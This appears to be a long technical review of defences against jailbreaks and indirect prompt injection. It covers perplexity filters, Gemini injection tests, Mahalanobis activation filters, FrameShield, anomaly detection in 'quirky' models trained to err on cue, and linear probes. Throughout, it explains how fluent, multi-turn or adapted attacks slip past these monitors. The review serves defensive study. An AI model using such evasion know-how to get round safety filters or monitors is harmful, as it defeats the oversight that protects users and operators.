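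When a filter misses an attack, the model doesn't always refuse it. Pratap and colleagues also ran 6,000 conversations in which the attacker spread a request over four messages. DeepSeek-r1, which had refused all the single-message attacks, gave harmful help in 75.7% of its conversations. Each message was polite and fairly harmless by itself, so a perplexity filter would have had little to detect.

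The researchers checked these conversations with a monitor that scored harmfulness instead of improbability. It raised an alarm in 306 of the 2,526 successful attacks (12%) and in 15% of the other conversations. The researchers count the alarms in the second group as false, but those conversations seem to have been failed attacks, in which case an alarm would have been correct. A score that takes meaning into account can still fail when the harmful purpose only emerges from several messages together.

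### Perplexity filtering for Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* tests attacks in which a harmless user asks the assistant to summarize an e-mail or a calendar invitation. An attacker has hidden instructions in that message, for example to send the attacker the user's passport number. Because the user isn't the attacker, the success rates don't carry over to jailbreaks. The detection results are more relevant because the filter scores the text of the message regardless of its goal.

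In the e-mail tests, which used early versions of Gemini 1.5, the filter caught 69% to 75% of the unreadable attacks at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. At the same rate, it caught none of the readable attacks that the researchers' two programs generated against Gemini 1.5 Pro.

The detection rate for unreadable attacks may be based on very few examples. The exact rate for Gemini 1.5 Pro is 68.75%, which equals 11 out of 16. If there were only 16 attack texts, the true rate could plausibly be between 44% and 86%.

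A later test with Gemini 2.0 and a calendar invitation seems to contradict the good result for unreadable text. The filter again had a false-alarm rate of 1%, but these are the success rates of the attacks:

| Attack program | Text | No filter | Filter added afterwards | Attack prepared against the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Ends in unreadable fragments | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |
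| Actor Critic | Readable | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| TAP | Readable | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |

The unreadable attack succeeded almost as often with the filter added afterwards as without it. The main reason is probably that the e-mail test measured the share of attack texts that the filter detected, while the calendar test measured the success rate of the single best text from each program over 500 conversations.

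The filter scores only the retrieved message, so a text that passes in one of the 500 conversations passes in all of them and keeps its full success rate. If a filter catches each attack text independently with probability 75%, the chance that at least one of n texts passes is 1 − 0.75ⁿ, which is 94% for ten texts and 99% for 16. A filter can therefore detect most of a program's output and still leave the attacker with a text that nearly always works.

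Other differences may have contributed. The researchers warn that their results for Gemini 1.5 often contradict those for Gemini 2.0. The unreadable attacks also begin with a readable paragraph, which dilutes a score for the whole text. In the e-mail tests, scoring windows of 20 tokens worked best, catching up to 90.5% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. If the calendar test scored the whole message instead, it would have missed more attacks.

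The drop for Actor Critic, from 96.8% to 65.4%, is unexpected for readable text. The filter apparently caught the texts that had worked best. A published Actor Critic example includes a line of computer code, which can raise perplexity. Among readable attacks, a filter may catch the ones with the oddest formatting.

### Why rewording doesn't remove the harm

Google's researchers also tried a defence in which another model paraphrased the retrieved message before it reached Gemini. In the calendar test, this reduced the success rate of the unreadable attack from 98.6% to 17.6%. The readable attack from TAP still succeeded 77.4% of the time, and 95.2% when the attacker had adapted it to the paraphrasing.

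Paraphrasing disrupts unreadable attacks because it replaces the exact tokens they depend on, but a good paraphrase keeps the meaning that a readable attack mainly depends on. The audit found much the same for jailbreaks. When Pratap and colleagues had a model rewrite each prompt in seven ways, attacks succeeded in 16% of conversations, compared with 13% without the defence. That difference is too small to show that rewriting made things worse, but rewriting clearly didn't help much.

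The same harmful request can have many ordinary wordings. A perplexity threshold low enough to catch one of them may still miss the others, although an activation filter might detect them.

### Does a filter make attacks more expensive?

Defenders can reply that a filter doesn't need to catch every attack to be useful. If it blocks unreadable attacks, attackers have to write readable ones, which may take more work or succeed less often.

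There is good evidence that filters can weaken unreadable attacks. It includes the high detection rates in the 2023 tests and the lower success rates of attacks adapted to the N-gram filter. In the Gemini calendar test, these adapted attacks succeeded 62% to 75% of the time, compared with 97% to 100% without a filter.

That last comparison overstates the protection, because an attacker can use any text that works. The readable text that TAP generated without the filter still succeeded 99.8% of the time. The researchers suspect that some defences give an attack program poor feedback during its search without making the model much safer. This could explain why TAP did worse when its search included the filter.

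If the filter catches a share r of attempts independently, an attacker needs 1 / (1 − r) attempts on average to get one through. In the invented example, this is about 270 attempts for the separate attacks and 1.1 for the partly overlapping ones. An attacker who switches to fluent text therefore avoids almost all of the added effort, if fluent attacks are no harder to make.

The Gemini tests suggest that they can be cheaper. These are the numbers of queries to Gemini 2.0 that each program needed to find its best text:

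| Attack program | No filter | Filter added afterwards | Attack prepared against the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (unreadable) | 125,188 | 62,594 | 50,075 |
| Actor Critic (readable) | 16,740 | 58,240 | 6,120 |
| TAP (readable) | 4,320 | 1,620 | 1,080 |

The query counts don't consistently rise with a filter. They measure difficulty unevenly, since each is for a different best text with a different success rate. But TAP needed far fewer queries than Beam Search in every column. The researchers also estimate that a highly successful attack on the undefended model cost less than $10 with Beam Search or Actor Critic.

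*SoK* makes a similar comparison for jailbreaks. The suffix program tried up to 256,000 candidate texts (500 rounds with a batch size of 512) and had a 13% success rate. LLM-Fuzzer, limited to 200 queries to the protected model, reached 49% with readable prompts. The two counts are not directly comparable, because an attacker can test suffixes on a private copy of an open model, while queries to a company's chatbot may attract attention. Still, the readable attacks needed neither much more computation nor a person to write each one.

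In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, the researchers say they believe that combining several defences will substantially raise an attacker's costs. They tested special safety training together with a warning in the prompt. The TAP attack succeeded 94.6% of the time with the training alone, 10.8% with the warning alone on the older Gemini 2.0, and 6.2% with both. This is evidence that defences can add to each other, but the experiment measured the attack's success rate instead of the attacker's costs, and neither defence was a perplexity filter. Testing the claim for perplexity filters would require measuring how much time or money the same attackers need to reach the same success rate with and without one.

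A filter that catches unreadable text can stop attackers who don't adapt, such as someone who copies a published suffix into a chatbot. It does much less against attackers who can choose their method. In *SoK*, blocking every suffix attack would have removed a method that worked 13% of the time and left one that worked 91% of the time.

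## Distance from normal in a model's activations

Two prompts with the same perplexity can produce very different activations. A filter that flags activations too far from those of normal prompts might therefore catch a fluent attack that no perplexity threshold would catch. It might also flag a harmless question because the normal prompts didn't cover its subject.

### Building the filter

The operator first chooses where in the model to measure. The simplest filters keep one vector per prompt, often the last token's, which can depend on the whole prompt. A filter can also average the vectors of all tokens, but a long prompt then dilutes the effect of a short suffix, much as it does in an average of surprisals.

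A distance filter's result can depend on which layer it measures. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* ranked harmless and malicious examples by their distance from each test prompt, layer by layer. Jailbreaks lay closer to the malicious examples in shallow layers but moved towards the harmless ones in deeper layers. A filter that measures only a deep layer might therefore classify such a jailbreak as normal. The paper's detector flags unusual paths through the layers instead of a single large distance, but it needs malicious examples for comparison.

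Next, the operator runs the reference set through the model and saves the chosen vector for each prompt. The filter needs only two summaries of these vectors, the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ. The mean gives the average value of each feature (each number in the vector). The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together.

### The Mahalanobis distance

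For a new prompt with the vector x, the filter computes

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

and flags the prompt if D exceeds the threshold. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula is simpler than it looks. It divides each feature's difference from the mean by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results, adds them up and takes the square root.

Correlation matters because a combination of values can be unusual even if each value is ordinary. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) has a distance of about 1.0, while (1, −1) has a distance of about 4.5, even though every coordinate in both points is one standard deviation from the mean.

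The formula also has a probabilistic meaning. If the activations of normal prompts follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) with density p, then

−log p(x) = D(x)² / 2 + constant

The left side is the counterpart of surprisal, with a Gaussian fitted to the reference set in place of the language model.

Accounting for the spread of the data can make distance much better at separating safe texts from toxic ones. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones. Straight-line distance from the safe mean had an AUC of 0.733, while Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread, had 0.944. These distances were measured on sentence embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that represent a text's meaning, so the gain may differ for a chat model's own activations.

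### A harmless outlier and an ordinary attack

Suppose a filter uses two uncorrelated features with a mean of (0, 0), standard deviations of 1 and 3, and a threshold of 3. Two prompts arrive:

| Prompt | Features | Calculation | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question about code | (4, 0) | √((4/1)² + (0/3)²) | 4 | Flagged |
| Paraphrased attack | (1, 3) | √((1/1)² + (3/3)²) | 1.41 | Passed |

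The filter wrongly flags the code question and misses the attack, even though it computes both distances correctly. The code question is four standard deviations from the mean on the first feature, perhaps because the reference set contained little code. The attack is one standard deviation from the mean on each feature, like many normal prompts. A threshold low enough to catch the attack would also flag the code question and at least 37% of normal prompts.

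The 37% comes from the formula exp(−τ²/2), which gives the share of normal prompts beyond a threshold τ when there are two Gaussian features. At τ = 3, the filter's nominal false-alarm rate is 1.1%, but this rate holds only for prompts like those in the reference set.

If programmers' questions vary as much as other prompts but centre on (3, 0), the filter flags 57% of them. If these questions make up 5% of harmless traffic, the overall false alarm rate is only 3.9%.

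The operator could add code to the reference set in proportion to its traffic. This moves the mean slightly and widens the first feature's standard deviation from 1 to about 1.2, so the share of code questions flagged drops to about 31%. But an attack at (3.3, 0), which the original filter would flag, now has a distance of about 2.6 and passes.

### Thousands of features

Real activation vectors are much longer. With 4,096 features, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the operator has to estimate all of them from the reference set. A set of 1,200 prompts can vary in at most 1,199 directions. The estimated variance in the other 2,897 directions is zero, so the matrix has no inverse and the formula can't be used.

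A larger reference set reduces this problem only slowly. Distances grow with the number of features, because each feature adds to the sum. For Gaussian data with 4,096 features, a typical normal prompt has a distance of about 64, and the formula gives a threshold of 65.6 for a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. If the operator estimates the covariance from 40,960 prompts, ten for each feature, some estimated variances are still too small by chance, and dividing by them inflates the distances of new prompts. A typical new harmless prompt then has a distance of about 67.5, so the filter flags nearly all harmless prompts.

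Typical texts also lie at similar distances from the mean. In embeddings with 1,024 features, Ganguly and colleagues found that safe texts formed a thin shell around the mean, with hardly any near the centre. A prompt at the exact mean would be very unusual, but its Mahalanobis distance would be zero.

A change in only one direction can also be harder to detect when there are many features. The next table covers the case where the operator knows the covariance exactly and attacks differ from normal prompts by a shift in a single direction.

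| Features | Threshold for 1% false alarms | Shift needed to catch half the attacks, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 11.7 | 6 |
| 4,096 | 65.6 | 15 |

The other features add random variation unrelated to the attack. This dilutes the attack's effect, just as ordinary tokens dilute the surprisal of a suffix.

One remedy is regularization, which keeps the estimated variances from getting too small. A common form, covariance shrinkage, mixes the estimate with a much simpler matrix:

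Σ′ = (1 − α)Σ + αs²I

Here s² is the average variance and I is the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. With α = 0.1 and s² = 1, a direction with an estimated variance of zero gets a variance of 0.1 instead, so the distance can be computed.

Another remedy is projection, which keeps only some directions. *TrajGuard* (2026) projects the activations using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the examples vary most, and then applies shrinkage to the covariance that remains. It fits one Gaussian to harmless prompts and another to malicious ones, so it also needs labelled attacks.

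Projecting activations onto the directions of greatest variance can discard evidence of an attack along with the noise. Those directions probably reflect how harmless prompts differ from each other, for example in language or subject, and an attack may change the activations in other directions.

### FrameShield: separating the framing from the goal

A filter could also try to use features more closely related to jailbreaks. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) notes that many fluent attacks keep a harmful goal and change only its framing, such as the story around it. Its detector, FrameShield, measures how unusual the framing is.

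To separate framing from goal, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite existing prompts, changing either the framing or the goal and keeping the other the same. This gave them 6,269 prompts, including the original goals. They then trained a small network to turn the chat model's activations into two shorter vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training moved the goal vectors closer together for prompts with the same goal, and the framing vectors closer together for prompts with the same framing.

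FrameShield fits a mean and covariance to the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts and rescales each direction by its standard deviation. It then drops the directions that account for 80% of the variance and computes the squared distance in the remaining directions. The threshold is the 95th percentile, which gives a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

The researchers report accuracy and F1, but these two figures also reveal how many attacks the filter caught:

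caught attacks as a share of all prompts = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

On Llama-2-7B, accuracy was 58% and F1 was 70%, which gives 49 caught attacks per 100 prompts. If half the prompts were attacks, FrameShield missed one attack, and the other 41 of its 42 errors were false alarms among 50 harmless prompts. That is a false-alarm rate of 82%. The published scores for all eight models fit a test set with about half attacks, and the same calculation gives these estimates for the version that uses the last layer:

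| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Estimated recall | Estimated false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58% | 70% | 98% | 82% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 75% | 99% | 65% |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 66% | 74% | 97% | 65% |
| Vicuna-13B | 76% | 79% | 90% | 38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76% | 75% | 72% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 76% | 67% | 9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82% | 79% | 68% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 79% | 74% | 60% | 2% |

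Rounding in the published scores could move most of the estimates by about five points, which is too little to explain a range from 2% to 82%. The harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the reference set, so the test conditions favoured agreement with the nominal rate. One possible cause is that FrameShield scores the directions in which harmless prompts vary least, where small errors in the estimated variance matter most.

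Another version uses 125 harmful and 125 harmless prompts to choose the best layer for each model, so it relies on some labelled attacks. It raised accuracy on Llama-2-7B to 80% and reached 94% on Qwen2.5-7B. But on kinds of goals missing from the reference set, accuracy fell to 65% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 81% to 59% on Vicuna-13B. It rose on three other models, so the effect of new kinds of goals is hard to predict.

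FrameShield also scored higher than Llama Guard on the machine-written attacks the collection started from, with accuracies of 96% and 60% on Llama-3-8B. The F1 scores suggest that these figures aren't directly comparable, because by the same formula, all of Llama Guard's correct decisions were on attacks, while about seven in eight of FrameShield's were on harmless prompts.

Scoring the framing alone has a deeper problem, because harmless prompts can use the same framing as attacks. The researchers made some of their harmless prompts by replacing an attack's harmful goal with a harmless one and keeping the framing. One asks for advice on protecting creative work from piracy, supposedly for a film script. If the network separated goal and framing perfectly, this prompt would have the same framing vector as a harmful prompt with the same framing, and FrameShield couldn't tell them apart.

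In practice, the goal and the framing are only partly separated. On Llama-3-8B, framing explained 22% of the variation in the framing vectors and the goal explained 18%. Some of FrameShield's success may come from this leftover information about the goal. Farzam and colleagues don't aim for complete separation, partly because safety checks may need information about how goal and framing interact.

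### Small changes in particular layers

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* looks for where jailbreaks change a model's computation by comparing average attention patterns and activation sizes across many harmless prompts with those across many jailbreaks. The activation sizes looked broadly similar, especially in Llama and Mistral models, but differed consistently in certain layers and token positions. The paper concludes that jailbreaks cause small, structured changes rather than a global disturbance.

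If they are right, a single distance over thousands of features would detect these localized changes poorly, for the reason shown in the table of shifts above. But the evidence that the changes are localized isn't conclusive. The maps align prompts by token position, so a difference in length between typical jailbreaks and typical harmless prompts could produce part of the pattern.

The researchers then tried to stop jailbreaks by skipping the affected layers. For each layer, they reduced the activations to 20 features and trained a classifier on them using labelled prompts. During the test, the model skipped every layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. They used a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training so that they wouldn't credit the new defence with refusals caused by that training.

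| Part skipped | Jailbreaks suppressed, of 100 | Harmless prompts still answered properly, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer output | 78 | 94 |
| Attention only | 61 | 92 |

The 94 counts usable answers to harmless prompts, not correct detections. The classifiers may have reacted to more than six harmless prompts, because a model can skip a layer and still give a usable answer. The paper counts garbled answers to jailbreaks as suppressed and doesn't report how many of the 100 jailbreaks succeeded without the defence, so the defence's real effect could be smaller than 78.

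The test is also narrow. It used only 100 harmless prompts, so the true share of spoiled answers could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. The training and test jailbreaks came from the same original collection, which was mostly role-plays and explicit instructions to ignore the rules and had no optimized suffixes. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked gave the model a persona and reinforced it throughout the prompt.

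### Code, other languages and unfamiliar subjects

Testing for false alarms requires harmless prompts that differ from the reference set. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) includes such a test of JailDAM, a detector for models that process both images and text. JailDAM contains a network that learns to compress and reconstruct harmless inputs. The network reconstructs unfamiliar inputs poorly, so JailDAM uses the reconstruction error as an outlier score.

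When the researchers added harmless questions about medical images, which JailDAM hadn't been trained on, the errors for these questions overlapped heavily with those for malicious inputs. The detector's AUC on the full benchmark was 78.9%. It rose to 91.5% when the researchers trained a second network on malicious inputs and compared the two networks' errors. This comparison measured whether an input looked more like the malicious examples than the harmless ones, rather than whether it looked unfamiliar.

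Ganguly and colleagues report much better results for a detector trained only on safe English text. They report an AUC of 99.6% for code and less than 2% variation in performance across more than 14 languages. Their detector takes embeddings from three separate models and compares each prompt with its nearest neighbours instead of measuring a single Mahalanobis distance.

These figures don't show that the detector lets harmless code through. In each test, the harmful prompts came from the benchmark, but the safe ones came from a held-out part of the general English collection. On the code benchmark, the detector had to separate harmful requests about code from safe requests on all topics, so one that flagged all code would have done very well. The results for other languages have the same problem if the safe prompts there were also in English, as the described procedure implies.

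They do offer one piece of evidence on harder harmless prompts. On a benchmark of requests that only sound harmful, they report 75% fewer false alarms than traditional methods. But they also argue that jailbreaks must by definition deviate from natural language, which is hard to accept because the perplexity of fluent attacks can be as low as that of harmless prompts, or lower.

Detectors that learn from labelled attacks can make the opposite error. The classifier in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which uses the path of activations through the layers, passed every prompt in a code benchmark and a maths benchmark but flagged 3% to 6% of the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. The detector in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, which compares prompts in other languages with stored attacks, worked well on typical jailbreak templates but missed most unsafe prompts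 in a more varied collection when the researchers kept false alarms very low.

None of these experiments measures how often a Mahalanobis filter on a chat model's own activations flags harmless code, foreign-language text or long documents. An operator whose reference set consists of short English questions should expect false alarms on all three, but would have to measure how often they occur.

### Unusual inputs and unusual ways of answering

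Unusual activations could mean that the model is processing unfamiliar text or that it is producing its answer in an unfamiliar way. A Swedish question about train times may be an unusual input, even though the model finds the answer much as it would in English. Conversely, a slight change to an ordinary sentence can make the model use a different method. A change in method matters more for jailbreaks, because a jailbreak has to get past the model's usual refusal.

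Researchers call the search for such changes mechanistic anomaly detection. To study it, they need prompts that look alike but make the model work differently. To get such prompts, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained the name Bob (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023).

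In the addition task, for instance, the model judges whether a sum is right. Given 23 + 41 = 64, it should answer "true" for Alice and "false" for Bob. Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he considers 74 correct. The researchers built 12 tasks of this kind and trained eight base models on each, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

Their detector avoided the problem of thousands of features by reducing each layer's activations to one number, a probe's estimate of whether the statement was true. It fitted a Gaussian to the vectors of these estimates from Alice's easy questions and scored new questions by their Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian. The probes learned from labelled true and false statements, but neither they nor the detector learned from Bob's answers.

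The test compared Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions. This is fairer than comparing them with the reference set, since difficulty alone could make a question look unusual. With one type of probe, the AUC was at least 0.99 on seven of the 11 tasks and 0.94 on addition. It was lower for capital cities (0.85), science questions (0.83) and authors of books (0.78), where the models' behaviour differed less between the two characters.

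### A harder test with more names

Every normal prompt in that experiment contained "Alice", so a detector could have succeeded by flagging "Bob" as a new input, without detecting the change in how the model answered. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) therefore used 16 "Alice-like" names for characters who answer correctly and 16 other names for characters who make errors. The reference set contained only four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other 12, so even the normal test prompts had unfamiliar names.

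With this change, the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral 7B improved only on modular addition (addition in which the result wraps around, as on a clock), and in many cases it did much worse. This suggests that the names had contributed to the good results with a single pair.

Johnston and colleagues compared many kinds of detector. These are the average AUCs across tasks for some of those that learned only from normal examples:

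| What the detector measured | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Estimated effect of internal parts on the answer | Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Estimated effect of internal parts on the answer | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Change in the answer after rephrasing | Size of the change | 0.506 | – |

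The local outlier factor compares the density of reference examples around a new point with the density around its neighbours. It can therefore handle normal prompts that form several separate groups, which a single Gaussian describes badly. Here it did somewhat better than Mahalanobis distance, but the two mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.97, so a more elaborate score on the same activations seems to add little.

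Detectors that measure how a model's internal parts affect its answer come closer to detecting a changed mechanism than activation detectors do. They agreed less with the activation detectors (the correlation was 0.60 in one comparison) and sometimes did modestly better than chance where activation detectors failed completely. Simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the results.

The task made a much larger difference than the type of score. These figures average over the detectors:

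| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City population | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Northern or southern hemisphere | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
| Positive or negative review | 0.488 | 0.528 |

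On Llama, the detectors did well on arithmetic but were close to chance on every other task. For three of those tasks (hemispheres, science questions and implied sentences), Llama hadn't properly learned to answer differently for the two kinds of character, so there was little for a detector to find. But Llama had learned to do so for city populations and reviews, and the detectors still failed on both.

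With modular addition on Mistral, by contrast, the detectors separated the characters well even though the model's answers barely depended on the character. The detectors must have responded to some other difference, possibly the names.

The science questions show how a change in harmless data can undermine the detectors. By accident, more than 99% of the correct answers in the reference set were "true", while more than 99% of those in the test were "false". Correct answers in the test were therefore abnormal too, and the detectors averaged close to chance or below it on both models.

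Another comparison makes the good results harder to interpret. On some questions, the two kinds of character give the same answer, even though one uses a faulty rule. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral had an AUC of 0.83 on these questions and 0.79 on those where the answers differed, so it wasn't detecting wrong answers as such. It may have detected the faulty rule even when the rule gave the right answer, or it may have detected the type of name.

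### From quirky models to jailbreaks

In the quirky models, an outlier score can sometimes detect a change in how a model answers even when the prompts are otherwise very similar, which is an advantage over perplexity. A jailbreak that causes an equally clear change inside the model could be detectable even if its text is fluent.

The experiments don't show that jailbreaks cause such a change. The researchers trained each quirky model to switch between two modes depending on a name, whereas a jailbreak has to work on a model whose developers trained it not to give the answer the attacker wants. A paraphrased attack may succeed because the model processes it like an ordinary question, so the model could produce the answer in a normal way.

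A change in the mechanism a model uses to produce its answers isn't evidence of harm. A model playing a confused wizard for a child's birthday party may deliberately give wrong answers to sums. A filter that flagged every such change would block this game along with any jailbreak that used the same kind of role-play.

The published scores also omit the false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold. Mallen and colleagues note that a threshold may be hard to choose when a detector learns from easy questions but must also accept correct answers to hard ones. A jailbreak filter has the same difficulty with any harmless prompt that its reference set doesn't represent. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. They conclude that such methods may be useful when the stakes are low but are not yet ready for high-stakes use.

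Nobody wrote the quirky prompts to evade a detector, but an attacker may try to evade one. Derya and Sunar (2026) point out in *Revisiting JBShield* that researchers have evaded activation monitors in tests, including outlier detectors based on Mahalanobis distance.

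## Classifiers trained on labelled activations

A probe uses the same activations as a distance filter but is trained on prompts labelled harmful or harmless. It could therefore pass a strange but harmless prompt and flag a harmful one written in ordinary prose, if it has learned to detect harm rather than some other difference between the two groups.

### A boundary instead of a distance

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each feature of the activation vector x by a weight, adds up the results and adds an offset b:

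score = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The sigmoid function then turns the score into a probability that the prompt is harmful:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

The boundary consists of the points with a score of zero, where the probability is 50%. As Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the score depends only on a prompt's position along the direction of w, so the prompt can move any distance at right angles to w without changing its score.

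Suppose one feature measures how much a prompt resembles code and another measures how harmful the request is. Among normal prompts, both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The distance filter has a threshold of 3, and the probe has the weights (0, 2) and an offset of −3:

| Prompt | Features | Distance | Probe score | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless code question | (4, 0) | 4 (flagged) | −3 | 5% |
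| Fluent attack | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 (passed) | 2 | 88% |

The probe classifies both prompts correctly because its weight for code is zero. Having thousands of features also hurts it less than it hurts a distance filter. In the earlier calculation with 4,096 features, a distance filter needed attacks to shift by 15 standard deviations to catch half of them at a 1% false-alarm rate. A probe with weights in exactly the right direction needs a shift of only 2.3 standard deviations to do the same, regardless of the number of other features.

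Training has to find the direction from the labelled examples because no real model has a single feature labelled "harmful". The operator first takes each feature of the saved activations, subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that features with large values don't dominate. An optimizer then adjusts w and b to minimize the average loss.

The usual loss is the surprisal of the correct label, which is −log p for a harmful prompt and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p is the classifier's probability that the prompt is harmful. If p is 88%, the loss is 0.13 for a harmful prompt and 2.12 for a harmless one.

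An activation vector from Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features, often far more than there are training prompts. In that case, some boundary almost always sorts all the training prompts correctly, even if the labels are random. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that the probe can detect jailbreaks, and the probe has to be tested on other prompts. The test result depends on where those prompts come from.

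### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

*False Sense of Security* trained probes on seven open chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap on either side, and used the last token's activations at the last layer. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Each dataset supplied at most 500 prompts.

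On held-out prompts from the same collections, accuracy was between 98.8% and 100%. The researchers then tried three collections that the probes had not learned from: Dolly, which is harmless, and AdvBench and HarmBench, which are harmful. These are the results for three of the models:

| Model | Harmful training prompts | Accuracy, familiar prompts | False alarms, Dolly | Recall, HarmBench | Recall, AdvBench |
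|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100% | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

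Across all seven models, the probes flagged 0% to 43% of the unfamiliar harmful prompts and 5% to 21% of the harmless ones. Many flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones. Six of the seven probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions did so when tested on Dolly's harmless prompts and HarmBench's harmful ones.

Grammar may explain this, because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions while Alpaca has many commands, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy". A probe that had only learned to tell questions from commands would do very well on held-out prompts from these two collections. It would also miss the harmful commands in AdvBench and flag harmless questions in Dolly, which roughly matches the results.

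Using larger models or other layers didn't reliably help. Probes on the first, middle and last layers of three models recognized only 23% to 46% of AdvBench. On familiar prompts, even first-layer probes were 94% to 98% accurate. The models have done very little processing by that layer, so fairly superficial features must be enough to separate those collections.

### What the probes had learned

The researchers next trained naive Bayes classifiers that use only counts of words and short word sequences. These classifiers add up the evidence from each word or sequence separately. If a word is 20 times as common in harmful training prompts as in harmless ones, each occurrence adds the natural log of 20, about 3, to the score for harm. On data similar to the training data, accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was usually above 95%.

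So vocabulary alone is nearly enough to classify these prompts. The probes' high accuracy is therefore unimpressive, but they may not rely on vocabulary, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

A more direct test used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three models still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts. For AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes correctly passed 21% to 37% of the harmless rewrites. After GPT-4o paraphrased these rewrites to remove the typical form of an instruction, the probes passed 83% to 100%.

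These probes clearly responded to form. The paraphrasing result is harder to interpret, because paraphrasing also repairs awkward phrases such as "make a bread", and those repairs may account for some of the improvement. The researchers paraphrased only the harmless rewrites, so the test doesn't show whether the probes would still have caught harmful requests in the new form.

The probes were also sensitive to individual words. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts that use alarming words or touch on alarming subjects, and 200 harmful prompts for contrast. For example, it pairs the harmless question "How can I kill a Python process?" with one about how to kill a person. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts. A perplexity filter would probably pass most of them because they are fluent English. Training on labelled activations can therefore reduce false alarms on odd text but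 introduce them on harmless prompts that sound alarming.

### Missing information or narrow training data?

The results don't establish the researchers' conclusion that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm". That conclusion would be right if the activations held no usable information about harm, because then no training set could help. But the same results would follow if the activations did hold that information and the training prompts gave the probe an easier way to separate the groups.

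One of their own experiments favours the second explanation. They asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts in each of four collections. The models can evidently compute something about harm, but a linear probe may not be able to find it at the last token of an ordinary prompt, when the model hasn't been asked about safety. The four collections were also easy ones that didn't include the XSTest prompts or the harmless rewrites.

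Doda (2026) provides stronger evidence in *Before the Last Token*, which also tests probes that use the last token. These probes were trained on the training data of SafeSwitch, a published defence that uses probes to trigger refusals. On three models, they detected 99.2% to 99.8% of AdvBench prompts and 96.2% to 100% of HarmBench prompts. Both studies included Llama-3.1-8B, on which the earlier probes detected 15% or 42% of AdvBench prompts, depending on the training set.

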